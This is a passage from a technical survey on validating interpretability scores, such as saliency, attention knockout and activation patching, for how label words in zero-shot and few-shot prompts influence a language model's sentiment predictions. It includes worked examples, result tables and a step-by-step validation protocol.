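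The gradient norm was usually the best of the gradient methods, and integrated gradients were the worst on all six tasks. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Raw attention mostly failed. In an extra test, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The gradient norm ranked the decisive example in the top two of ten in 37.6% of cases, compared with 29.8% for input × gradient and 22.7% for integrated gradients. Chance would give 20%.

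Ye and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients fail because the path from a blank prompt to the real one passes through inputs that no longer represent the same task. That is another reason to change only the label words in the baseline.

Deleting examples worked best overall in the main tests but was still unreliable. With Gemma-2-2B, it ranked the decisive example in the top two in 93.1% of cases on the adding-or-doubling task, but in only 52.5% to 59.0% on the other four tasks with competing rules. Without the decisive example, the model often used a default rule, and if that rule was correct, the deletion changed little. Deleting the label words could likewise change little in a model that answers "positive" or "negative" by default, even if it uses the label words when they are present.

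In a workshop study, Datta and colleagues judged integrated gradients more favourably for few-shot prompts. They also found that later examples generally received higher scores, which matches results from methods that do not use gradients. The two assessments may be compatible, because a score can track how much each example affects the prediction without identifying the one that logically determines the rule. The position effect is another reason to run both orders of the label words.

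*Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps* also applies input-level scores to few-shot sentiment prompts. It reports that flipping the labels of the solved examples changed the saliency maps significantly, especially in larger models, while replacing sentiment words in the examples with neutral ones changed them less. These results suggest that the scores respond to label words, but not that they accurately measure how much those words influence the answer.

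The choice of method seems to matter more for short texts. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation of how well such scores reflect a model's behaviour, found that methods differed by 11.8% on SST-2 but by less than 2.1% on the longer IMDB reviews. The results also varied with the wording of the prompt, and the model's confidence did not predict them. Anyone working with SST-2 should therefore compute at least two types of score and check whether they agree for each prompt.

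### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Suitable score | Cost per review | Typical failure on label words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the answer depend on the target's direct reading of the labels? | Label-to-target saliency, computed from $\Delta$ | One forward and one backward pass | Misses influence through other tokens |
| How much does attention carry from the labels to the target? | Norm-weighted attention | One forward pass | Includes information that has no effect on the choice |
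| What is the labels' total influence? | Gradient norm, for sensitivity | One forward and one backward pass | Has no sign and does not locate the influence |
| What is the labels' total influence? | Integrated gradients with a baseline that changes only the labels | One forward and one backward pass per step, often 20 or more | Depends on the replacement words |
| What is the labels' total influence? | AttnLRP | About one forward and one backward pass | Shares depend on the rule for splitting products |
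| Which route did the influence take? | Information flow routes, minus those of a comparison prompt | One forward pass for each prompt | Can drop the label that opposes the answer |

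## Checking the score with controls and interventions

A label-to-target score must be compared with a baseline, and the one Wang and colleagues chose, $S_{ww}$, favours the label words. In the last layer, only links into the target can still affect the answer, so $S_{wp}$ and most of the links in $S_{ww}$ are zero.

Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, with label tokens at positions 15 and 30, and every link into the target has the same saliency $s$ in the last layer. The prompt has 780 links from earlier to later tokens. Of these, 43 lead into the label tokens and two lead from them to the target, which leaves 735 for $S_{ww}$. Only 37 of the 735 end at the target, so

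$$S_{pq}=s,\qquad S_{ww}=\frac{37\,s}{735}\approx0.05\,s$$

$S_{pq}$ is about 20 times $S_{ww}$, although the label words are no different from any other token.

In the second-to-last layer, a link into a token other than the target can affect the answer only if the target attends to that token in the last layer. The scores that are zero in the last layer therefore become small values here, and the distortion fades gradually towards the earlier layers. Running the same analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights gives an idea of how large the distortion is, because any gap between that model's curves must come from the architecture.

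### Comparison words and attention sinks

The final-row share avoids this problem. In the example it is 2/40, or 5%, if we include the target's link to itself. This equals the label tokens' proportion of the prompt, so dividing the share by that proportion gives 1, the value for tokens with no special role. The division also makes scores comparable across reviews of different lengths. With 20 more review tokens of equal saliency, the share would fall to 3.3%, but the ratio would stay at 1.

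The average token is still a weak comparison, because the average includes articles and punctuation. Ordinary words in the same grammatical role as the labels are a better one. For example, the instruction could be "The sentence may be short or long. Classify its sentiment as positive or negative." Like the labels, "short" and "long" are common adjectives joined by "or", but they don't name a permitted answer. Position also affects scores, so the experimenter should run a second version with the two pairs in the opposite order and average the results.

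The first token of the prompt complicates any comparison based on attention. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with documenting in 2023 that this token receives disproportionate attention regardless of its meaning. They suggested that this happens because attention weights must sum to one, so attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first position suits this role because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later token can attend to it and attention never brings new information into it.

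*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) tested how much the attention sink depends on position by inserting a fixed placeholder token during pre-training. A placeholder near the start of the text drew attention away from the first token, but one placed more than about 16 tokens in did not. The sink's value vectors also varied much less than those of other tokens. In the translation model NLLB-200, language tags and punctuation marks drew the excess attention, so sinks aren't always at the start.

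Unlike the saliency score, raw attention does not correct for sinks, so *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) set the first token's attention to zero before comparing the two measures on written-out reasoning. The remaining attention maps looked much like the saliency maps, and the paper proposes attention as an approximate substitute. That comparison relied on plots of individual cases, and a study of named options, discussed below, found less encouraging correlations with the effects of interventions. The final-row share is worth reporting both with and without the first token, because if the sink holds half the saliency, leaving it out doubles the label words' share.

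### Blocking attention to the label words

Comparisons show whether label words score higher than other words, but not whether the answer would change without them. Attention knockout tests this by blocking attention between chosen tokens during a run. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer. This makes the attention weight between them zero, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

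"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, on about 1,200 prompts each, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", whose subject is "Beats Music". The experiment blocked the last token's attention to selected earlier tokens, over nine layers at a time in GPT2-XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers. The prompts were zero-shot but listed no permitted answers, so the result supports the method but is not evidence about label words.

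Blocking a single layer is often too weak a test, because the target can read the same information in the next layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) therefore blocked several layers together. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocked attention from the final token to whole regions of few-shot puzzle prompts, and cautions that the effect depends on both the prompt and the group of layers. That paper reported effects as a percentage of the original log-probability, which makes the same absolute change look larger in a more confident model. Reporting the change in the logit difference $\Delta$ avoids that problem.

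An experimenter also has to decide which later tokens to block from attending to the label words. In the earlier two-layer example, "positive" contributed 0.4 to $\Delta$ directly and 0.8 through the word "Sentiment". Blocking only the link from "positive" to the target lowers $\Delta$ by 0.4, while blocking its links to all later tokens lowers $\Delta$ by 1.2. Only the first knockout tests the links that $S_{pq}$ measures. The second measures the label word's total influence through attention, which can be large even when $S_{pq}$ is small.

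Some software hides a token from all later positions by setting its stored key and value vectors to zero, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) did for words that made a model change language. This differs slightly from blocking the link, because a zero key gives a match score of zero and, since $e^0=1$, the token still takes some attention away from the others. In that study, zeroing these vectors only in the late layers had no effect. The effect grew as the zeroing started earlier, back to layer 17, by which point the model had already copied the trigger information to later tokens. A knockout that starts too late can therefore miss a word that had a large effect.

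### Rescaling can reverse the result

The saliency score treats the other attention weights as fixed when a link is removed, but knocking out the link before the softmax rescales them. In the one-head example, the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about the pair of labels.

| Link removed | $\Delta$, weights fixed | P("positive") | $\Delta$, weights rescaled | P("positive") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
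| None | 2.3 | 0.909 | 2.3 | 0.909 |
| "positive" | 1.1 | 0.750 | 1.57 | 0.828 |
| "negative" | 2.7 | 0.937 | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| Both labels | 1.5 | 0.818 | 2.5 | 0.924 |

With fixed weights, removing both labels lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.909 to 0.818, so the label words seem to support the answer. With rescaling, removing them raises the probability to 0.924, so they seem to work against it. The results differ because rescaling moves the labels' attention to the other tokens, which contribute more to $\Delta$ per unit of attention. The two labels together contributed 0.8 with 40% of the attention, or 2 per unit, while the remaining tokens contributed 1.5 with 60%, or 2.5 per unit.

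The saved gradients can predict the rescaled effect too. Let $s_m$ be the signed product of weight and gradient for token $m$, computed from $\Delta$ in one head, and let $a$ be the total attention on the blocked tokens $B$. The predicted change in $\Delta$ is

$$\delta_{\text{fixed}}=-\sum_{m\in B}s_m,\qquad \delta_{\text{rescaled}}=-\frac{\sum_{m\in B}s_m-a\sum_m s_m}{1-a}$$

where the sum without a range covers all tokens. For both labels, the second formula gives $-(0.8-0.4\cdot2.3)/0.6=0.2$, which matches the table. In a real model, both formulas are first-order estimates, and the experimenter adds them up over heads.

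The appropriate test of $S_{pq}$ is a knockout with fixed weights, which sets the chosen entries to zero after the softmax. However, the weights then sum to less than one, which never happens in normal use, so a large effect may partly reflect an unfamiliar state. Running both versions of the knockout takes little compute. If they produce effects in opposite directions, "the label words support the answer" is too simple a description of what the head does.

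Attention sinks affect the size of the difference. If the first token holds 60% of a head's attention and a label word holds 10%, knocking out the label word and rescaling multiplies the other weights by only 1.11, and most of the freed attention goes to the first token. Knocking out the first token instead multiplies the remaining weights by 2.5, which could disrupt the model considerably. The first token is therefore a poor control for a label-word knockout.

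### A knockout study with named options

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports the published test closest to a zero-shot prompt with named labels. It studies Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among listed options. The input contains a question, then each option as a name with a one-sentence description, then the text, with no solved examples. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes one score per marker. The test texts were synthetic, and one of the four sets of options was positive, negative and neutral.

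To separate the effect of names from that of descriptions, one experiment moved each name onto another option's description and measured how often the model chose the option with the right name over the one with the right description. A fine-tuned version of the model did so for 66.9% of 320 items. Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 (counted from zero) reduced this to 16.2% (95% interval 12.6% to 20.7%). Blocking other kinds of links, such as those from the markers to the question or the text, changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any group of four layers, so the main effect is unlikely to be just general disruption.

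Accuracy with the original names fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%, because the descriptions were enough to find the right answer. Similarly, if a review alone makes the sentiment clear, blocking the label words could leave accuracy unchanged even though the model normally uses them.

In one control, Khan and colleagues blocked all attention from the markers to the text in all 28 layers, and accuracy with the original names was still 90.3%. The model can hardly classify a text without using it, so the information probably reached the markers through other tokens or through two extra layers that follow the encoder. Therefore, if a target-only knockout has no effect, that does not show that the label words are unimportant.

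Attention weights predicted the effects of these knockouts for groups of layers but not for individual heads. Across 13 groups of layers, attention from markers to their option's name had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. Khan and colleagues call this figure suggestive because the groups overlap. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between this attention and the effect of disabling the head was 0.01. Disabling even the most influential head reduced the choice of the wrongly placed name by only 8.8 points. These correlations use raw attention, not saliency, but a similar gap could exist for $S_{pq}$, so agreement at the level of layers is no reason to trust a ranking of heads.

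Laya is a fine-tuned encoder in which every token can attend to every other, so its layer numbers can't be used to predict those of a decoder such as Llama. The layer numbers were hard to predict even for Laya. Khan and colleagues wrote down 12 scorable predictions in advance, and nine failed, including the prediction that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network.

### Swapping label words between prompts

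Activation patching replaces a state with a real state from another run, which usually disturbs the model less than removing the state. When the labels come before the review, their states are the same for every review, so the two runs must use different labels.

A simple pair is the running prompt and a version that says "short or long" instead of "positive or negative", provided the words take up the same number of tokens. The experimenter runs both prompts with the same review, copies the states at the label positions from the first run into the second at one layer, and calculates how much of the original logit difference returns:

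$$\text{restoration}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{replaced}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}}-\Delta_{\text{replaced}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 2.3 with the original prompt, 1.8 with the replacement words and 2.2 after patching, restoration is $(2.2 - 1.8)/(2.3 - 1.8) = 0.8$. This ratio is unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same $\Delta$. If they differ by 0.05, an error of 0.05 in the patched value changes the ratio by 1. Averaging the numerator and the denominator over reviews before dividing keeps a few such reviews from dominating the result.

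A second pair reverses the label order, with "positive or negative" in one prompt and "negative or positive" in the other. Both prompts contain the same words, so patching between them isolates the effect of label order. A third pair uses "positive or negative" in one prompt and "good or bad" in the other. If patching in the label states from the "good or bad" prompt raises the logits of both "good" and "bad", the label words influence which words the model uses to answer.

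Repeating the copy at different layers shows when the information moves to later tokens. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, copying the name tokens' original states into the swapped prompt restored 93% of the original margin at layer 12, 56% at layer 16 and none at layer 24. Copying the markers' states restored 4% at layer 12 and 90% at layer 16. These figures come from the two sets of options they had used to select components. On the other two sets, which included sentiment, copying the markers' states restored only 70% at layer 16. In both cases, the name information had moved to the markers by the later layers, and restoring the name tokens' states no longer helped.

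In the running prompt, the label tokens correspond to the names and the target position to the markers. If $S_{pq}$ peaks in the layers where patching the labels stops changing the answer and patching the target starts changing it, the score probably identifies the right depth. But patching the labels also changes the information that reaches the review tokens, so this test covers indirect influence as well. The same was true when Tigges and colleagues replaced information at commas.

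To match $S_{pq}$ more closely, the experimenter can replace only the value vector that the target reads at each label. If $v_p$ is the original vector and $v'_p$ the replacement, the first-order change in $\Delta$ is

$$A(q,p)\,g_q\cdot(v'_p-v_p)$$

where $g_q$ is the gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to the head's output. The saliency score corresponds to $v'_p=0$. It therefore compares the label word with no information at all, while patching compares it with another word. Two words with similar value vectors can have high scores while swapping them has almost no effect. In that case, the model draws on whatever word fills the label's place in the sentence, and the particular word matters little.

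### Deleting and replacing words in the prompt

With a closed model, the experimenter can only edit the prompt. Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, developed the ZIP score, which measures how much each word in a zero-shot instruction affects the answer. GPT-4 generated replacements for each word, both synonyms and related words from the same category, and a further version left the word out. After filters for grammar and similarity to the original, about nine versions per word remained. For classification tasks, the score is the percentage of edited prompts whose answer differs from the original one:

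$$\text{ZIP}(w)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d_t(P,P_j)$$

$P$ is the original prompt, $P_j$ is one of $k$ edited versions, $N$ is the number of test questions, and $d_t$ is 1 if the answer to question $t$ changes and 0 otherwise. The models' outputs were somewhat random, so some answers would change even without an edit. To account for this, the researchers also ran the original prompt repeatedly and used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether edits changed the output significantly more than repetition did.

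ZIP was first validated on 20 prompts with an obvious key word, such as "green" in "Say the word green". For GPT-4o mini, ZIP ranked the key word highest in 90% of the prompts, compared with 60% for LIME, an older method that removes random words and fits a linear model to the results. ZIP also did better than LIME on the three other models, ranking the key word highest in 90% to 100% of the prompts. These prompts are an easy test because the key word is the required answer, whereas a label list names two answers and does not determine which is right.

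The main tests used seven instructions and 150 questions from each dataset. For GPT-4o mini, the most important word in "Let's think step-by-step" was "step-by-step" on two sets of mathematical questions (scores of 28.4 and 5.8) and "think" on a set of common-sense questions (3.8). Scores were higher on tasks where the model was less accurate. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report correlations between score and accuracy stronger than −0.9, but each instruction's correlation is calculated from only three datasets. Part of the relationship may also be noise, because an uncertain model is more likely to change its answer after any edit.

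The study tested instructions for reasoning and translation, so it offers a method for studying label words but no results about them. Applying the method requires two changes. If the experimenter replaces "positive" with "favourable", the answer "favourable" should count as the same class. It also makes more sense to remove or replace both labels together, because removing one leaves a list with only one option. A high ZIP score would then show that the answers depend on the list, but not whether the target reads it directly. Like an input-level score, it measures overall dependence, so it supports $S_{pq}$ only indirectly.

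A low score may mean that the model already learned the labels in training. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, removed different parts of task descriptions and retrained T5 and BART models each time. Removing the list of labels lowered classification performance by 15.9 points for label sets that had not occurred in training, but changed it by only 0.1 points for sets that had. Removing the explanations of the labels lowered performance by 6.1 points for new sets and 13.2 points for familiar ones. The prompts contained two demonstrations, so this is few-shot evidence, and retraining could have let the models adapt to the missing text.

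"Positive" and "negative" are very familiar labels. If the same pattern holds in zero-shot prompts, deleting them would often change the model's answer little, while deleting an unusual pair such as "critical" and "admiring" could change it much more. Testing both pairs helps determine whether a small effect occurs because the model tends to use familiar labels even when the prompt omits them.

### The original tests on few-shot prompts

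Wang and colleagues supported their account with two further tests on few-shot prompts, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In the first, they isolated the label words by setting their attention to all earlier tokens to zero, either in the first five layers or in the last five. They measured label loyalty, which is how consistently the model predicts the same label with and without the change, and word loyalty, which compares the five most likely next words:

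$$\text{word loyalty}=\frac{|V\cap V'|}{|V\cup V'|}$$

$V$ and $V'$ are the sets of the five most likely words before and after the change. For one news article, the model predicted the label "World" in both runs. The five most likely words were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After isolation in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The two sets share no words, so the word loyalty was zero. For this article, isolation changed the form of the answer but not the ranking of the labels.

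Isolating the label words in the first five layers had a marked effect overall, while isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating randomly chosen non-label words, had little effect. The pattern was the same in LLaMA-33B on SST-2 when "A" and "B" replaced the sentiment words and the prompt contained eight demonstrations per class. Those labels carry no sentiment, so their effect depends on the information their states receive from the demonstrations.

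These experiments test $S_{wp}$, because they cut the links into the label words. They left in place the links from the label words to the target, which $S_{pq}$ measures. The weak effect in the last layers is partly guaranteed, because cutting links into a label word in the last layer cannot change the answer, and in the layers just before it, the target has only a few steps left to read the altered state. In a labels-first zero-shot prompt, the same operation would separate the labels from the instruction and from each other, but not from any review.

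In the second test, Wang and colleagues checked how well attention from the target to the label words predicts the model's answer. They added up the attention weights of all heads in a layer and used the total on each label word to predict whether the model would choose that label. They scored these predictions with AUC-ROC. For two classes, this is the probability that "positive" receives more attention in a randomly chosen prompt that the model answers with "positive" than in one that it answers with "negative". Random predictions score 0.5, and the average over the four datasets approached 0.8 in the deep layers.

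They then added up the excess over 0.5 across the layers. If $e_i$ is the excess in layer $i$ of a model with $N$ layers, the share reached by layer $l$ is

$$R_l=\frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_l}{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_N}$$

In an invented four-layer model with scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, $R_l$ would be 0, 0.09, 0.45 and 1. In both real models, $R_l$ stayed near zero in the shallow layers and rose mainly in the middle and deep ones. Wang and colleagues describe it as the proportional contribution of the first $l$ layers to the prediction. However, $R_l$ adds up correlations and doesn't measure how much any layer changes the output. It also always reaches 1 in the last layer, even when the correlations are weak.

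This evidence is closer to $S_{pq}$ because it concerns the same links, but it is still correlational. Once the state at the target favours "positive", its query may match the key of the word "positive" more closely. The attention would then be a result of the answer instead of its cause, which is most plausible in the deep layers where the correlation is strongest. Wang and colleagues come closer to a causal test with their method for raising accuracy, which multiplies these links by learned factors.

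The same test is easy to run on a zero-shot prompt. When the labels come before the review, their keys are the same for every review, so within a head only the query at the target can change how attention divides between them. The logarithm of the ratio $A(q,\text{positive})/A(q,\text{negative})$ is the difference between the two matches, $z_{q,\text{positive}}-z_{q,\text{negative}}$, and sinks or longer reviews do not affect it. An AUC-ROC near 0.5 for this quantity in every head would be strong evidence that the target does not pick an answer by attending to the matching label.

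### A protocol for validating the score

Whether a score passes validation can depend on the control. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a test in which removing the most attended tokens had no larger effect than removing random ones. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) ranked attention weights in 24 text classifiers by size, by gradient and by the product of the two, then removed them in order until the decision changed. In most of the models, ranking by gradient or by the product required removing considerably less attention than ranking by size, often about 0.25 of the total less. This supports multiplying attention by its gradient, although these classifiers were not prompted language models.

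Correlating scores with the effects of removing components is a more direct check. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) did this for another attribution score in five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each layer, it selected five components across the range of scores and removed them one at a time. Higher scores went with larger effects in every model, though the relationship was noisier for attention than for feed-forward networks. Late layers dominated the attention results, so a correlation across the whole network may partly reflect depth.

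For $S_{pq}$ in a zero-shot sentiment prompt, the procedure could look like this:

1. Divide the reviews into two sets. Use the first to choose the layers and the second for all reported results. Write down the expected direction and location of the effect before running the second set.
2. For every review, add up the signed products for the links from the label tokens to the target over all heads in the chosen layers. The negative of this sum is the predicted change in $\Delta$.
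3. Block the same links after the softmax without rescaling, and record the actual change in $\Delta$. Repeat the knockout with rescaling and use the second formula above for the prediction.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes across reviews, separately for each group of layers. Also plot one against the other. A score can rank reviews correctly and still predict effects that are only half as large as the real ones.
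5. To check the saliencies of individual heads, block one head at a time and compare the size of each effect with that head's saliency. Blocking several heads together shows only their net effect, because opposite contributions cancel.
6. Choose random control tokens from the instruction, equal in number to the label tokens and at similar positions, and leave out the first token. Repeat the knockout for 100 different draws. If the label words have a larger effect than all 100, the probability of a result this extreme by chance is about 1%. Include the matched pair "short or long" as a separate control.
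7. Calculate 95% intervals by resampling whole reviews, because links within a review are not independent. For answers that flip, a binomial interval is enough. With 40 flips in 400 reviews, the rate is 10% and the Wilson interval runs from 7.4% to 13.3%.
8. Correct for the number of layers tested. With 48 layers and a 5% threshold, two or three would appear significant by chance. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful model for this step and the previous ones. It blocked links to a culturally associated word and, as a control, to an unassociated one, compared averages for 66 items with paired tests, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries across models.
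9. Repeat the analysis with the labels in reverse order and with a less familiar label pair. If the correlation holds for only one of the versions, report the score as valid for that prompt alone.

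## What the scores show when the prompt contains solved examples

Most findings about label-word scores, and the main theory about them, come from few-shot prompts. Wang and colleagues propose that label words act as anchors. In the early layers, information from each demonstration's review moves to the label word after it. In the later layers, which they take to start at about the model's midpoint, information moves from the label words to the target position, where the model predicts its answer. The layer curves for $S_{wp}$ and $S_{pq}$ suggested this account. Their formula sums over heads before taking the absolute value, so opposite contributions can cancel, but they report quite similar results with the order reversed.

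Either half of this hypothesis could be wrong even if the other is right. A label word's state could hold a review's content that the target never uses. The target could also use the label words only for the names of the possible answers, while its classification of the new review depends on information from elsewhere.

### Attention over label words as a classifier

Wang and colleagues express the second half as a formula. They treat the attention weight on a class's label word as an estimate of the probability that the model chooses that class. If $u$ is the query vector at the target and $k_{p_i}$ is the key vector at the label word of class $i$, then

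$$P(i)\approx A(q,p_i)=\frac{\exp(u\cdot k_{p_i}/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le q}\exp(u\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare class $i$ with the last class, $C$:

$$\log\frac{P(i)}{P(C)}\approx\beta_i\cdot\hat x,\qquad \hat x=\frac{u}{\sqrt d},\qquad \beta_i=k_{p_i}-k_{p_C}$$

This has the form of logistic regression, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an input's features. The features are the entries of the target's query vector, and the weights are differences between the label words' key vectors. The model computes these weights from the demonstrations, rather than learning them from labelled data as an ordinary logistic regression does, and they stay the same for every new review that follows those demonstrations. In the one-head example, attention weights of 0.30 on "positive" and 0.10 on "negative" give a log ratio of $\log 3$,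 or about 1.1, in favour of "positive".

The algebra is exact if we assume that attention stands for probability, but that assumption leaves out the value vectors. Attention to "positive" favours the answer "positive" only if the value vector at that position raises the word's logit. Wang and colleagues found a correlation between attention and predictions, which supports the assumption on average but not for any particular head.

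Logistic regression usually also has an intercept, a constant for each class that does not depend on the input. Wang and colleagues add one by multiplying the attention weight by a learned factor:

$$\hat A(q,p_i)=e^{\beta_0^i}A(q,p_i)$$

Every head in every layer gets its own factor for each class. For SST-2 and GPT2-XL, that makes $2\times25\times48=2{,}400$ factors.

### Re-weighting the label words

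To train these factors, Wang and colleagues kept one demonstration per class in the prompt and used four further examples per class as training data, with the model itself unchanged. They compared the result with ordinary prompts that contained either one demonstration per class or all five. (AGNews had room for only three.)

| GPT2-XL accuracy (%) | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
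| One demonstration per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five demonstrations per class | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
| One per class, with learned factors | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

The gain on SST-2 is large given only eight training reviews, but most of the average improvement comes from SST-2 and EmoC, where the model initially scored close to or below chance. On TREC, the learned factors were barely better than adding the same examples to the prompt.

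The factors may work largely by correcting a preference for one label. Suppose training doubles the weight on "negative" in the one-head example from 0.10 to 0.20. The logit difference then falls from 2.3 to 1.9. If the head gives "negative" the same attention for every review, the difference falls by 0.4 every time, which has the same effect as subtracting a constant from the output. Such a correction can raise accuracy considerably, as prior matching did for Flan-T5. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with an output correction, or with learned factors on words other than the labels. Their result shows that adjusting the links from label words to the target is an effective way to change the model's answers, but not that the unmodified model relies on those links more than on others.

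### Keeping only some of the states

Wang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by compressing the demonstrations, which required no training. They ran the demonstrations through the model once, stored the states of selected tokens at every layer, and put only those states in front of the new text. The label words' states were not enough by themselves, so the main version also kept the states of formatting words such as "Sentiment:". One comparison replaced the label words' states with those of an equal number of other words chosen at random. Another supplied the formatting and label words as plain text, without the reviews.

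| What remains of the demonstrations | GPT2-XL accuracy (%) | GPT-J accuracy (%) | GPT-J label loyalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90 | 56.82 | 100 |
| Formatting and label states | 45.04 | 55.59 | 89.06 |
| Formatting states and the best of 20 random sets | 41.72 | 52.34 | 71.10 |
| Formatting states and random words' states | 39.96 | 31.51 | 49.03 |
| Formatting and label words as plain text | 38.77 | 40.83 | 53.45 |

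Averaged over the four datasets, GPT-J lost only 1.2 points with the compressed version, while GPT2-XL lost 6.9. In GPT-J, plain text did much worse than the stored states, so the states must contain useful information from the reviews.

It is less clear which states contain the review's content. The colon after "Sentiment" also follows the review, so its state can hold that content as well as the label word's can. The random-word versions keep that colon and still do worse, but they also remove the label words, which name the answers. A cleaner test would keep the original formatting states and replace the label states with ones computed without any review. If accuracy did not drop, the content would be coming from the formatting, with the label words supplying the names of the answers.

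### Predicting which classes the model confuses

If attention works like a classifier, two classes whose label words have similar keys should be hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues tested this in GPT2-XL on TREC, which has six question types. They found the ten directions in which the target's query vector varied most across questions, projected the keys onto these directions and scaled each projection by the amount of variation. With $\hat k_{p_i}$ for the result, the predicted separation of two classes is

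$$\frac{\lVert\hat k_{p_i}-\hat k_{p_j}\rVert}{\max_{s\ne t}\lVert\hat k_{p_s}-\hat k_{p_t}\rVert}$$

Low values predict confusion between two classes. These values were compared with how well the model's probabilities separated each pair of classes over the 500 test questions. The measure correctly identified the most confused pair, "Description" and "Entity", and did reasonably well on two pairs that involve "Abbreviation". The evidence is two heat maps of 15 pairs, with no correlation coefficient reported. Similar keys could also be a by-product of similar meanings, which might cause the confusion in some other way.

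Two-class sentiment has only one pair of labels, so its distance divided by the largest distance is always 1, and the formula as it stands is uninformative. An experimenter would have to compare unscaled distances across different label pairs. Even then, the keys may predict little, as Li and colleagues found for zero-shot prompts.

### The token before the label

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) looked for where the content of a demonstration is easiest to find. They used Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six classification datasets, including SST-2, usually with four demonstrations. For each of 512 texts, they found the 64 most similar texts, once by the model's states and once by a separate sentence encoder, and calculated the overlap between the two sets. Random states would give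 an overlap of 12.5%.

The best match came from the token just before the label, such as the colon in "sentiment:". Label words matched clearly less well, even though texts with the same label share the same label word, which raises their score on this measure. Cho and colleagues therefore propose a circuit with three steps. The model encodes the text at the colon, then copies that encoding to the label word. At the final colon, it finds the label words whose copies resemble the new text and uses their label information. The model copied the encoding to the same extent when the wrong label followed a text. The proposed circuit agrees with the anchor hypothesis about the order of events, but in it the text's content reaches the colon first and the label word second.

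To test the circuit, they removed the attention links for each step in Llama 3 8B, which averaged 68.55% with its links intact. As a control, they removed the same number of links at random.

| Links removed in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration texts to their colons | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| New text to the final colon | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Demonstration colons to their label words | −3.42 | −0.18 |
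| Label words to the final colon | −10.22 | −0.06 |
| *For comparison: no demonstrations at all* | −17.90 | |

$S_{pq}$ measures the links from the label words to the final colon. Removing these links caused a drop of 10.2 points, about 57% of what the demonstrations contributed, while removing random links had almost no effect. This is good causal evidence that the target uses information from the label words, but the other 43% of the benefit remained without these links.

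Cho and colleagues describe several such bypasses. The model can turn its encoding of the new text directly into an answer, as it must in a zero-shot prompt. Several copies of the circuit can run side by side in different heads and layers. The final colon can take information from the colons of earlier demonstrations, which have already gone through the same steps. Removing the links between colons lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

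The small loss from cutting the colon-to-label links suggests that the copying step matters little in this model, or that the same content can reach the label words directly from the text. Wang and colleagues' isolation test cut both routes at once, so its result cannot separate their effects. The first row also needs caution. Removing the links in that row hurt more than removing the demonstrations entirely, so the broken demonstrations must have misled the model in some way.

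The depth of the effect fits the anchor hypothesis less well. Removing the links from label words to the final colon in only the lower half of the layers lowered accuracy by 10.0 points, and removing them in all layers lowered it by almost the same amount. In Llama 3 8B, most of the transfer of label information that accuracy depends on therefore seems to start before the midpoint. The experiment did not remove the links in the upper half alone, so later transfer could still matter when the earlier links are intact.

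### Template words and stopwords

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the model process four demonstrations normally, then limited which of the demonstrations' states the new text could attend to. They sorted the tokens into template words such as "Answer:", stopwords such as punctuation and conjunctions, and the remaining content words. The new text could always attend to the instruction and the label words.

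On SST-2, Llama 2 7B scored 50.4% without demonstrations and 93.2% with full demonstrations. It scored 61.0% when only the label words and content words of the demonstrations were visible, 78.1% with the label words and stopwords, and 82.6% with the label words and template words. For Llama 2 13B, demonstrations reduced to label and content words lowered accuracy to 56.0%, from 90.8% without demonstrations.

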